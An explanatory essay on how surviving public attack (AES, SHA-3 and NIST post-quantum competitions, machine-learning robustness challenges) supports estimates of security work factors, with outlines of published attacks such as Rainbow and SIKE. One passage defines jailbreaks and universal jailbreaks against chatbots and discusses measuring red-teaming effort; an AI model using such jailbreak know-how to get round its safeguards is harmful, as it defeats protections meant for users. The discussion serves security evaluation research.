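# Public cryptanalysis competitions and machine learning robustness challenges as sources of confidence

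## What is a work factor, and why does surviving attack count as evidence for one?

Cryptography keeps information secret from people who may intercept it. Its basic tool is the cipher, a procedure that makes a message unreadable using a key, a short secret that sender and receiver share. Cryptanalysis is the attempt to recover the message or the key without permission. Since the 1970s, governments and research groups have chosen several standard ciphers through competitions. In the later ones, designers publish their proposals and anyone may try to break them. The best known produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data.

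Machine learning researchers do something similar. They invite outsiders to attack image classifiers and chatbots in open challenges, on leaderboards and in contests with prize money, and count how often the attacks succeed. People in both fields hope to gain confidence from this, but knowing that nobody has broken a system yet is different from knowing that breaking it takes a lot of work. When does the amount of attack a system has survived justify concluding that breaking it takes at least a certain amount of work?

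### Work factor and bits of security

The idea of a work factor comes from the analysis of physical security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, comparing the effort needed to get around a protection with a potential attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing each guess at a terminal may well give up, while a large computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in under half a second.

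Cryptographers usually count operations instead of money, and write the count as a power of two. The standard definition is the *security strength* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the AES competition. Under this definition, a system has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand. NIST leaves open exactly what counts as an operation, but the choice has a limited effect, since a unit 256 times larger lowers the figure by only eight bits. NIST's guidance on keys lists strengths from 80 to 256 bits, with a note that 80 is no longer enough.

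The smallest version of AES uses a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. In an interview quoted in 1Password's *AES Encryption isn't Cracked*, the cryptanalyst Andrey Bogdanov imagined a trillion machines that each test a billion keys per second. Together they would test 10^21 keys per second and take 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or about 10.8 billion years, to try every key. On average, they would find the right key halfway through, after about 5.4 billion years.

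A search time means little unless the search speed is also given. The speed can also be used to work out the key length, as students do in *CSC 580* at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. If someone in fifteen years can build a machine that tests 2^60 keys a second, and the search should still take a thousand years on average (about 2^35 seconds), then a 96-bit key is long enough.

### Why the number is not a proof

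These calculations give the work needed to try every key. That method works against any cipher with a short key, so the result is an upper limit on the work factor, but the calculations don't rule out an attack that takes less work.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon considered simple substitution, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, or 88 bits. Shannon estimated that a machine testing one key per microsecond would need about three trillion years to find the right one, though he took 26! at half its true value, so six trillion is nearer. Yet people solve these ciphers with a pencil, because they can test a guess about part of the key without knowing the rest. Counting letter frequencies in a 200-letter message cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about 10^12. If every test could halve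 the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough to find the right one among all 26!. Shannon thought this piecemeal solution "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems".

The figure that cryptographers state for a cipher in use therefore combines a calculation of the work required by the best known attack with a belief that no attack requires less. For AES with a 128-bit key, the best published attack takes about 2^126.1 operations, roughly a quarter as many as a full search. At Bogdanov's speed, that would take 2.9 billion years, which presumably explains his figure of "more than two billion years".

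The calculated part can only fall as people find better attacks, and when it falls, the cipher was that weak all along. MD5, a hash function (a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint), appeared in 1992 with the conjecture that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take 2^64 operations. Nobody publicly refuted the conjecture for twelve years, although the method that refuted it would have worked on the day MD5 was published.

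NIST is inconsistent about whether its figures are lower or upper bounds. Most of the definitions it has collected refer to the work "required" to break a system, which is a lower bound. Two refer to the work "expected to suffice", which is an upper bound. Its entry for a related term, *estimated maximum security strength*, describes the figure as an estimate that depends on explicit and implicit assumptions. But the security categories for NIST's newer public-key standards explicitly call for a lower bound. At the highest level, any attack must require resources comparable to or greater than those needed for a key search on a cipher with a 256-bit key. A cryptographer who accepts such a bound because attacks have failed is making what one may call the work-factor reading, which takes a record of survived attacks to mean that a break requires at least a given amount of work.

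Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret, meaning that an enemy who intercepts the coded text learns nothing about which message it holds. Such a cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which in practice means a key as long as everything one will ever send. With a short key and a longer message, usually only one decipherment makes sense, and a full search will find it. For simple substitution in English, about 30 letters are enough. The message is then protected only by the work needed to find that decipherment. To prove that this work is large, one would have to rule out every easier method, including those nobody has thought of, and mathematicians have no technique for doing this with practical ciphers. Even a general proof that secure short-key ciphers exist would settle the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science.

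Shannon proposed two substitutes for such a proof. A designer can try to describe the possible methods of attack in terms general enough to cover them all, and build the cipher to withstand them. Or the designer can make breaking the cipher require solving a problem already known to be laborious, which would give "a lower bound of sorts". Much of public-key cryptography relies on hard problems in this way, but confidence in it still depends on failed attempts. The reason for thinking it laborious to factor very large numbers is that many able people have looked for a fast method and have not found one.

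### What failed attacks are worth

If a cipher could be broken with little work, skilled people who looked for a way to do it would have some chance of finding one. When they fail, such an attack is less likely to exist, and the better their chance of finding it was, the stronger this evidence is.

A designer's failure to break his own cipher is very weak evidence that it is secure. In a memo to amateur cipher designers in *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break, and that it is not even hard. The novelist Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, but the idea is older, since *Schneier's Law* quotes Charles Babbage making a similar complaint in 1864. Schneier says people mistakenly offer their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable.

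His remedy is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available, which he calls the only way to "prove" that others cannot break an algorithm. "Prove" is too strong, because years of analysis still give only an upper limit on the work factor and a better-supported belief that no easier attack exists. He reports that his team spent over 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, their own entry in the AES competition, breaking simplified versions and studying modifications. Partial breaks like these are more informative than failure alone, because they show that the attackers were competent and how far short of breaking the full cipher they stopped.

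An unbroken record also means little if few people have tried to break the cipher. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier imagines a bridge builder whose first three bridges fell down and whose fourth has stood for a month and two rainstorms. He writes that a competent analyst can break most weak ciphers after a short review, and that in most cases nobody looks at the rest again. Those ciphers stay unbroken because nobody is studying them. One argument for competitions is that they get many analysts to study the same few targets at the same time. Bernstein (2014) reports in *Cryptographic competitions* that people generally credit the AES competition with a tremendous increase in confidence in some block ciphers. He maintains a website devoted to such competitions, so he is hardly neutral, and he is reporting an opinion, not a measurement. The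 public record also excludes any attacks that intelligence agencies have found and kept secret.

How much surviving attack counts as evidence also depends on what the attackers knew. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key. Shannon adopted the same assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", and as realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Saltzer and Schroeder added that if only the key is secret, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. A secret design may have gone unbroken because attackers didn't know how it worked,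 and a single leak would end that protection. An analyst can also count the possible values of a random 128-bit key, but nobody can say how many bits an attacker's ignorance of the design is worth.

### The same terms in machine learning

Ordinary testing cannot replace attack. Schneier notes in *Security in the Real World* that a person can watch an encryption program encrypt and decrypt a file and still have no idea whether it is secure. Security engineers face an adversary who repeatedly makes the wrong thing fail at the wrong time, not just the random faults that safety engineers plan for.

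An image classifier can score well on ordinary tests and still fail badly under attack. A classifier is a program that has learned from labeled pictures to name what a new picture shows, and researchers usually grade it by its accuracy on pictures it has not seen. In the early 2010s, they found that tiny, calculated changes that a person would not notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture. A picture changed this way is called an adversarial example.

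A contest over adversarial examples must limit how much the attacker can alter a picture, since otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. A common rule caps the change in every color value, for instance at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If x is the original picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker looks for an altered picture x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ 8 for every color value i and f(x′) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may make any change within the limit.

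Nobody can measure that share by trying every change. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, which allows up to 17^3072 candidates, or about 10^3780. Researchers instead report the share of pictures on which every attack they ran failed. This figure is an upper limit on the true share, for the same reason that the work required by the best known attack is an upper limit on the true work factor. For some classifiers and some pictures, researchers can prove that no permitted change succeeds. Nobody has proved the equivalent for AES, but the proofs for classifiers tend to cover only small changes.

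The huge number of candidates protects the classifier no better than 26! keys protected simple substitution. An attacker who has the classifier's internals can compute a gradient, which shows for each color value whether raising or lowering it moves the output toward a wrong label. The attacker can often reach an adversarial example by following the gradient for a few dozen steps, without searching through the candidates.

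An attacker who has the program and the learned numbers inside it (its weights) has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box testing is the nearest equivalent to Kerckhoffs's principle, but it differs greatly in that the owner of an ordinary classifier usually has no secret left once the weights are out, while a published cipher still has a secret key.

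An attacker who knows how a defense works may still attack it badly. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge to target a particular defense. The distinction matters because some defenses merely spoil the gradient that standard attacks follow, so they pass the standard tests while adversarial examples remain as plentiful as before. Shannon had seen cipher designers make the same error of relying on resistance to known attacks. He wrote that systems built to resist all the known methods had later given rise to new methods that broke them, and concluded that "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily".

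For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the corresponding term is jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a set of forbidden requests. Attackers can usually submit any text, with no limit on how much they alter it, and somebody has to judge whether the reply counts as a success. Most outsiders who attack the leading commercial models have only black-box access. Their attacks take hours, messages and money, and there is no agreed way to convert these into operations.

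Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that the work factor of many protections can't be calculated directly, because they can be defeated only by indirect means, such as waiting for a hardware failure or searching for an error in the implementation. They added that reliable estimates of how long such a search will take are very hard to make. Looking for a jailbreak resembles searching for an error much more than it resembles a key search. If a chatbot holds out for thousands of hours, that figure may reflect only how long one particular group happened to search, rather than how much work it takes to find a jailbreak.

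## How did the AES and SHA-3 competitions build confidence?

NIST ran the AES competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1970s cipher whose 56-bit key had become short enough to find by trying every possibility. Ten years later it ran the SHA-3 competition because cryptanalysts had found serious weaknesses in SHA-1, the government's standard hash function. NIST left most of the attacking to outsiders, many of whom had entered their own designs and so had good reason to break the others.

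### The AES competition, 1997 to 2001

Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) describe the procedure and NIST's reasons in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. NIST announced its plan on January 2, 1997, discussed the criteria at a public workshop in April and called for submissions on September 12. It wanted a block cipher, which encrypts data in pieces of a fixed size. The blocks had to be 128 bits long and the keys 128, 192 or 256 bits. Designers had to publish their cipher and let anyone in the world use it without royalties. NIST would judge security first, then "cost" (mainly speed and memory) and qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

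On August 20, 1998, NIST presented 15 candidates from twelve countries at a conference. The first attacks came there, when cryptographers who heard the talk on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, quickly found ways to break it. Four of the six who wrote up the result had helped design rival entries, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen on Serpent and Bruce Schneier and Niels Ferguson on Twofish. Nearly 200 people came to the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, according to Dworkin (1999). By Bernstein's count, cryptanalysts had publicly broken five of the 15 candidates within twelve months.

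In August 1999 NIST cut the field to MARS (from IBM), RC6 (from RSA Laboratories), Rijndael (from the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen), Serpent and Twofish. The ten it dropped included five that nobody had broken. Researchers submitted 37 papers on the finalists for the third conference, in April 2000, and NIST posted them all several weeks ahead so that attendees could prepare. It also received and published 136 sets of comments. The comment period closed on May 15. NIST announced its choice of Rijndael in October and issued the final standard on December 6, 2001.

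The selection team decided against scoring the finalists numerically because people disagreed about the weights. It also declined to name a backup cipher, partly because nobody could tell which future breakthroughs a backup would resist. Nechvatal and colleagues reported no attack on the full version of any finalist, but they described judging how much security the finalists provide as "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem".

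### Reduced-round attacks and the security margin

The team did have one kind of evidence to guess from, attacks on shortened versions of the finalists. Each finalist scrambles a block by repeating a similar step, called a round, many times, and cryptanalysts who can't break the full cipher try to break versions with fewer rounds. Rijndael treats the block as a square of 16 bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table (the S-box), shifts the rows, mixes the four bytes in each column and combines the result with part of the key. With a 128-bit key, Rijndael uses 10 rounds and omits the column mixing from the last one.

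Daemen and Rijmen themselves published the first attack on versions of Rijndael with fewer rounds. The attacker has the target encrypt 256 blocks that differ only in one byte, which takes each of its 256 values once. After three rounds, the 256 results add up (in binary, without carrying) to zero in every byte position. To attack four rounds, the attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes that round for one byte position and checks whether the sum is zero. A wrong guess passes about one time in 256, and a second set of 256 blocks usually rules it out. This takes 2^9 chosen blocks and about 2^9 operations. Attacking five rounds takes 2^40 operations, and attacking six takes 2^72 operations and 2^32 chosen blocks.

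A group drawn mostly from the Twofish team then reduced the work needed to attack six rounds to 2^44 operations and attacked seven rounds with 2^120. The seven-round attack also requires the encryptions of 511 out of every 512 possible blocks. Someone who had collected those could read almost any message by looking it up, without knowing the key.

NIST also ran statistical tests on the finalists, and the results show that ordinary testing would have revealed little. Rijndael's output looked random from the third round on, yet an attacker who can get 512 chosen blocks encrypted can break a four-round version almost immediately.

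The security margin is the distance between the most rounds anyone has attacked and the full number. Nechvatal and colleagues reported these counts:

| Finalist | Full rounds | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's judgment of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds, plus 16 simpler mixing rounds | 11 core rounds without the mixing rounds, 5 with all of them | high |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 (256-bit key) | adequate |
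| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 (256-bit key) | high |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | high |

NIST used these counts only as a first approximation. A cipher can be secure with ten rounds even if nine are breakable, though cryptanalysts tend to extend attacks round by round. Rounds also differ between ciphers. Twofish needs two rounds to change as much of the block as Rijndael changes in one. The measure also penalizes whichever design attracts the most scrutiny. The only attacks NIST knew of on versions of Twofish weakened only by removing rounds came from its own designers, who were also attacking other teams' ciphers, and this may partly explain Twofish's high margin.

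Some commenters wanted more rounds, for instance twice as many as the best attack had reached, which would have given Rijndael 14 rounds with a 128-bit key. NIST refused because commenters disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, researchers would have had to redo much of the performance analysis, and Rijndael's designers had said its security margin was sufficient.

So far the designers have been right about the 128-bit version. Attacks still reach only seven of its ten rounds, leaving aside methods that only speed up the search through all keys. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean brought the seven-round attack below 2^100 operations, with a similar reduction in the blocks it needs, and AI-run cryptanalysis sped up a seven-round attack again in 2026. Attackers have thus reduced the work of breaking seven rounds by a factor of at least a million without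 reaching an eighth, so the cipher's survival is not due to neglect. But no formula converts the three remaining rounds into an amount of work for an attacker.

The 256-bit version has fared worse in theory. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked all 14 rounds in about 2^99.5 operations, assuming that the attacker can obtain encryptions under several keys with a known mathematical relation. Systems that choose their keys at random don't give an attacker such related keys, so the result had little practical effect, but it does show that a security margin holds only for a stated kind of attack.

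### The biclique attack on the full cipher

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^126.1 operations. It sorts the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups of 2^16 closely related keys, so that much of the computation for one key can be reused for others in its group. The attack is named after the structure that makes this possible, a biclique, which links each of 2^8 intermediate states to each of 2^8 ciphertexts, with one key for each link. Testing all 2^16 keys in a group then takes about as much computation as 2^14.1 encryptions.

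The attacker still has to consider every key and only saves about three quarters of the work on each. The attacker must also get 2^88 chosen ciphertext blocks, about five billion billion gigabytes, decrypted under the victim's key, while a plain search needs only one or two known blocks. Nobody replaced AES because of the attack. Strictly speaking, it covers all ten rounds, which would reduce the security margin to zero. Cryptographers don't count it because it exploits no particular weakness that a later attacker could build on, and similar savings are available against many other ciphers.

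### Ruling out attacks in advance

Attackers' failure to break Rijndael was only one source of confidence in it. By the late 1990s, the two strongest general methods against block ciphers were differential and linear cryptanalysis. In the differential method, the attacker encrypts pairs of blocks with a chosen difference and guesses the path, called a trail, that the difference will take through the rounds. If a trail has probability p, the attacker needs roughly 1/p pairs to observe it. The linear method similarly relies on approximate equations between input and output bits.

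In his 1995 doctoral thesis, Daemen developed the wide trail strategy, a way to design ciphers that resist both differential and linear cryptanalysis. Rijndael follows this strategy.

1. A byte that differs between the two blocks goes through the S-box, and the attacker has to guess what difference comes out. The best guess is right with probability 2^-6.
2. The column mixing guarantees that if any byte of a column differs, at least five of the eight bytes going in and coming out differ. Two consecutive rounds therefore involve at least five such guesses.
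3. The row shift sends the four bytes of each column to four different columns. This forces at least five columns to take part over four rounds, each with at least five differing bytes, which makes 25 guesses.
4. A trail over four rounds therefore has a probability of at most 2^(-6 × 25), or 2^-150.

Only 2^128 different blocks exist, so an attacker cannot collect enough pairs to use such a trail, and the full cipher has ten rounds. The same count of 25 gives a similar bound for linear trails.

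This is a proof about a class of attacks. Anyone can check it on paper, and it holds no matter how cleverly someone searches for trails. Nechvatal and colleagues noted that Rijndael and Serpent allow relatively clean analysis of this kind because they combine key and data with a single simple operation. The other finalists mix several operations, so their designers had to rely more on estimates. A rival researcher proved that one estimate in the MARS submission was wrong.

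The bound treats the rounds as independent and covers only single trails, though an attacker might exploit many trails with the same start and end. It also doesn't cover the attack with the sets of 256 blocks, which follows no trail. That attack works because every operation in Rijndael acts on whole bytes, which also makes it easy to count the minimum of 25 active S-boxes.

Other critics thought this tidy structure might allow an algebraic attack. One warned NIST that if five rounds could be written as a formula with only a million terms, an attacker with two million known blocks could solve for the key. Nobody had analyzed how fast the formula grows. No such attack has appeared, but confidence on this point does depend on people having looked for one and found nothing.

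### SHA-3 and Keccak's 24 rounds

*Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) describes a process that NIST modeled on the AES competition and ran on a larger scale. After workshops in 2005 and 2006, NIST published draft criteria in January 2007, revised them in response to comments and issued the call for submissions on November 2. NIST again put security first, followed by cost and then design qualities. These included simplicity, because designs that are easy to analyze give more confidence.

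| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2008 | submission deadline | 64 |
| December 10, 2008 | first round | 51 |
| July 24, 2009 | second round | 14 |
| December 9, 2010 | finalists | 5 |
| October 2, 2012 | winner | Keccak |

About 200 cryptographers worked on the SHA-3 submissions, four times as many as for AES. Bernstein notes that eight of the 13 submissions NIST initially rejected have never become public. Most of the broken candidates were broken early, as with AES. During the first round, submitters conceded that about ten of their designs were broken. Volunteers ran a public website, the SHA-3 Zoo, that listed every known attack on each candidate. No practical attack has since broken a finalist from either competition, whereas some candidates in NIST's later post-quantum competition were broken much later in the process.

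NIST let designers make small changes between rounds, and attacks prompted some of them. Keccak began with 18 rounds. In 2009 Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Willi Meier, two designers of the rival BLAKE, found a way to tell 16 rounds of Keccak's inner function apart from a random function. This didn't break the hash function, but Keccak's designers raised the number of rounds to 24.

Keccak works on a state of 1,600 bits, which it scrambles with those 24 rounds each time it takes in a piece of the file. Part of the state, called the capacity, is never directly combined with input or released as output. *Some notes on SHA-3* (2014) quotes the designers as saying that the security level comes from the capacity and the safety margin from the number of rounds. For example, a capacity of 512 bits gives 256-bit security if the scrambling has no weakness an attacker can use. Each finalist had a proof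 of this general form, showing that the whole hash function is secure if its inner parts are. The proofs don't establish that the inner parts are secure, so cryptanalysts had to examine those.

Chang and colleagues compared margins by counting the most rounds attacked by methods for finding collisions, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. They judged Keccak's margin "very large". In early 2012, Itai Dinur, Orr Dunkelman and Adi Shamir had published actual collisions for four rounds. Ten years later, Jian Guo and colleagues had a theoretical attack on six rounds of one version, SHAKE128, that takes about 2^123.5 operations, compared with 2^128 for the general method that works on any hash function. That leaves a margin of 18 of the 24 rounds against this type of attack. The margin is smaller by other measures. At the time of selection, statistical irregularities that an attacker cannot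 obviously use had been found for about half the rounds.

Daemen helped design Keccak as well, and he and Gilles Van Assche proved by computer search that no differential trail over six rounds has a probability above about 2^-74. The full 24 rounds consist of four such stretches, so the bound for all of them is about 2^-296. The bound is weaker per round than Rijndael's, and Keccak makes up for it with more rounds.

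Security margin influenced the choice of Keccak in 2012 more visibly than it had the AES decision in 2000. Chang and colleagues wrote that NIST could hardly have chosen the finalists Grøstl or JH without seriously considering adding rounds. But they reported that Keccak had received somewhat less deep analysis than BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein, so the decade of attacks since 2012 adds substantially to confidence in Keccak. NIST also wanted a design unlike SHA-2, its existing standard, so that one discovery would be unlikely to break both.

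### How competitions can fail

NIST argues that competitions "can focus the attention of cryptographers around the world", in a passage that Bernstein quotes. In 2014, its advisory committee urged it to use open competitions where appropriate. The committee had been examining how Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe contains a deliberate weakness, had entered a NIST standard through the ordinary process. Bernstein can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition. He still has doubts about competitions, which he knows well from competing in several and organizing one, CAESAR.

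He questions whether competitions concentrate attention. Few people are able and willing to do cryptanalysis in public, and a competition gives them dozens of new designs to study. Narrowing the field helps, but little time then remains. Cryptanalysts had nine months to comment on the five AES finalists, and NIST announced its choice five months later. A group of European experts complained that the effort on the finalists had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES.

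Bernstein also illustrates the risk of a deadline with invented numbers, and says that someone should collect real ones. Suppose that designers have proposed 1,000 systems, and that cryptanalysts broke 100 of them within three years and ten more over the next twelve years. A competition that picks at random from the 900 systems still unbroken after three years has at least a 10 in 900 chance, or about 1.1%, of picking a breakable one. He argues that cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user draws a weak key, yet accept a risk like this when choosing the cipher. The risk is higher if the competition favors speed and faster designs are more likely to be broken late.

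Bernstein thinks competitions favor speed. NIST ranked security first and called Serpent's security margin high and Rijndael's adequate, but it chose Rijndael. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Bernstein estimates that Serpent reaches 128-bit security with 12 of its 32 rounds and Rijndael with 8 of its 10. With only those rounds, Serpent would take about 75 bit operations per bit of data and Rijndael about 160, although Rijndael would probably still be faster in software on the processors of the time. Serpent looked slow largely because its designers had cautiously included many extra rounds. Bernstein says he had Serpent's loss in mind when he stopped at 20 rounds for his own cipher, Salsa20. The speed figures were also unreliable. Two groups measured Rijndael on similar Pentium processors and reported 1,276 and 320 cycles per block.

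A participant may also want the result to be weak. According to an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA worked with IBM on DES before IBM submitted the final design. The agency wanted a cipher that most attackers could not break but a very well-funded one could, and it asked for a 48-bit key. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, and they settled on 56 bits. Public analysis makes this harder to repeat, but Bernstein points out that an agency can hire consultants to enter a competition on its behalf.

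The AES evaluators missed a weakness that they had specifically considered. Fast AES software reads S-box values from tables in memory, at positions that depend on the key. Processors fetch recently used entries faster than others, so the time an encryption takes reveals information about the key. Nechvatal and colleagues had listed table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks" and counted Rijndael's operations among the easiest to protect. In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key by timing a server's replies. Around the same time, Dag Arne Osvik, Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered an encrypted disk's key from 65 milliseconds of measurements, using a program that ran on the same machine. Many newer processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid the tables, but Bernstein writes that the mistake still causes security problems. Extra rounds would not have helped, since the attack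 works for any number of them. The estimate of 2^126.1 operations is unaffected, because it assumes an attacker who sees only the cipher's input and output blocks.

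## When did the breaks come in the post-quantum process?

Cryptanalysts broke few AES and SHA-3 candidates late, so those competitions provide little data on how long a flaw can stay hidden. NIST's next large process provides much more. NIST started it to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods in general use, because a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break both using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The replacements, called post-quantum schemes, run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe a quantum computer can't solve quickly.

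NIST wanted key-establishment schemes and signature schemes. A key-establishment scheme lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key for a cipher such as AES. A signature scheme lets the owner of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it.

### From the 2016 call to the current candidates

NIST issued its call in December 2016 and received 82 submissions by the deadline a year later. It accepted 69 of them as complete.

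| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | first round | 69 |
| January 2019 | second round | 26, after several teams merged |
| July 2020 | third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | first selection | 4 chosen, 4 kept for a fourth round |
| August 2024 | first standards | 3 published |
| March 2025 | fourth-round selection | HQC |

In 2022, NIST chose Kyber for key establishment and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Their names as standards are ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FN-DSA and SLH-DSA, as listed in Latacora's *Cryptographic Right Answers* (2024). NIST had still not issued its draft standard for Falcon in mid-2026, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. By then, ML-KEM already protected most of the traffic handled by Cloudflare, a large network operator.

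Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead, and NIST chose it as a backup in case someone finds a fast way to solve the lattice problems.

To get more variety in signatures too, NIST opened a separate process and accepted 40 candidates in July 2023. It cut them to 14 in October 2024 and to nine in May 2026. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) explain the choice of the nine in NIST's internal report IR 8610. Four of them (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) are multivariate schemes, in which a forger would have to solve a large system of quadratic equations. In FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, the signer proves knowledge of a secret without revealing it. SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves, and HAWK uses lattices.

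Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it after Anthropic disclosed an attack found with its AI model Mythos. Eight candidates remain in the third round. The teams had until August 14, 2026, to submit changes. NIST estimated in its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) that the round would take about two years.

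### Early and late breaks

Some of the 69 submissions lasted only days or weeks. Lorenz Panny published working attacks on Guess Again and RVB, and Bernstein and Tanja Lange broke HK17. Early breaks are normal when many new designs appear at once. China published the candidates in its own process, NGCC, in September 2026, and researchers broke five of them on the second day, according to *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026).

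The breaks of Rainbow and SIKE came more than four years into the process. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had published Rainbow, a multivariate signature scheme, in 2005, and NIST named it a finalist in 2020. Later that year Ward Beullens described Rainbow in simpler terms, hoping to make it easier for cryptanalysts to study. He also found attacks that reduced the estimated computation needed to recover a key by a factor of about a million for the smallest third-round version.

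In February 2022 he published a much better attack. The smallest second-round version of Rainbow has a public key of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, each taking one of 16 values. The key also hides a set of secret vectors (lists of 96 values) at which every equation gives zero. The attack looks for one of them.

1. The attacker picks a vector at random and uses it to derive 64 linear equations from the public key. For about one pick in 16, at least one of the secret vectors satisfies all of them.
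2. Linear equations are easy to solve, and these leave only 32 of the 96 unknowns free.
3. The attacker then solves the 64 original quadratic equations in the 32 remaining unknowns. If there is no solution, the attacker picks another random vector.
4. Once the attacker has one secret vector, the rest of the secret key is comparatively easy to compute.

Beullens (2022) reports an attack that recovers a Rainbow secret key in 53 hours on average on a standard laptop. The attack works on parameters that Rainbow's designers had meant to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Five months later, NIST announced its first selection, which did not include Rainbow.

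On July 5, 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a key-establishment scheme, as a candidate for the fourth round. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published their attack on it on July 30. They recovered a key for the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and for the largest in under 21 hours.

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind SIKE in 2011. Each party's secret is a path of many small steps (isogenies) from one elliptic curve to another, and each party publishes the curve at the end. To let the two parties combine their secrets, each must also publish where the path sends certain points on the starting curve. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that an attacker could exploit this information in some unusual variants of the method, though not in SIKE.

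Castryck and Decru's attack uses the points to check guesses about part of the path. The attacker guesses the first few steps, joins two curves into a two-dimensional object, and follows that object through a further series of maps. If the guess is right, the result splits into two separate curves, by a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. A wrong guess almost never passes this test, so the attacker can find the path a few steps at a time, which is the piecemeal solution that Shannon described for simple substitution. Kani's theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their method. Cryptanalysts who didn't know it, or didn't see its relevance, could have gone on studying SIKE for years without finding this attack.

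A flaw can also go unnoticed through the whole selection process, as happened with SFLASH, a multivariate signature scheme that Jacques Patarin, Nicolas Courtois and Louis Goubin designed for cheap smart cards. The European NESSIE project, which evaluated cryptographic algorithms from 2000 to 2003, recommended it along with two other signature schemes. In 2007 Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Adi Shamir and Jacques Stern broke it. After a few minutes of preparation with the public key, they could forge a signature on any message in about a second.

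SFLASH's designers had started from a 1988 scheme that Patarin himself broke in 1995, and had repaired it by leaving some equations out of the public key. Dubois and colleagues found a way to reconstruct the missing equations, after which Patarin's attack worked again. NESSIE's evaluators knew of that attack, but nobody found the reconstruction step during the project's three years.

### Bernstein's failure rates

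Bernstein had earlier called for real failure rates, and in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) he collected them from the 69 first-round submissions.

He counts a submission as broken if its smallest proposed parameters are known to be easier to break than AES-128. Parameters are the sizes that designers choose, such as the number of equations, and AES-128 is the benchmark because NIST's lowest security category requires a break to be at least as hard as a key search on it. Bernstein compares the failure rates of three overlapping groups:

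| Group | Broken by the time of the paper |
|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 48% |
| Submissions still unbroken at the end of the first round | 25% |
| Submissions that NIST advanced to the second round | 36% |

The first two percentages imply that cryptanalysts broke 33 submissions, 21 during the first round and 12 of the 48 survivors (25%) later. In Bernstein's invented example, only about 1.1% of the systems that survived the first three years failed afterward. The 25% and 1.1% figures aren't directly comparable, because the real submissions had about 13 months before NIST's first cut, but the gap is very large.

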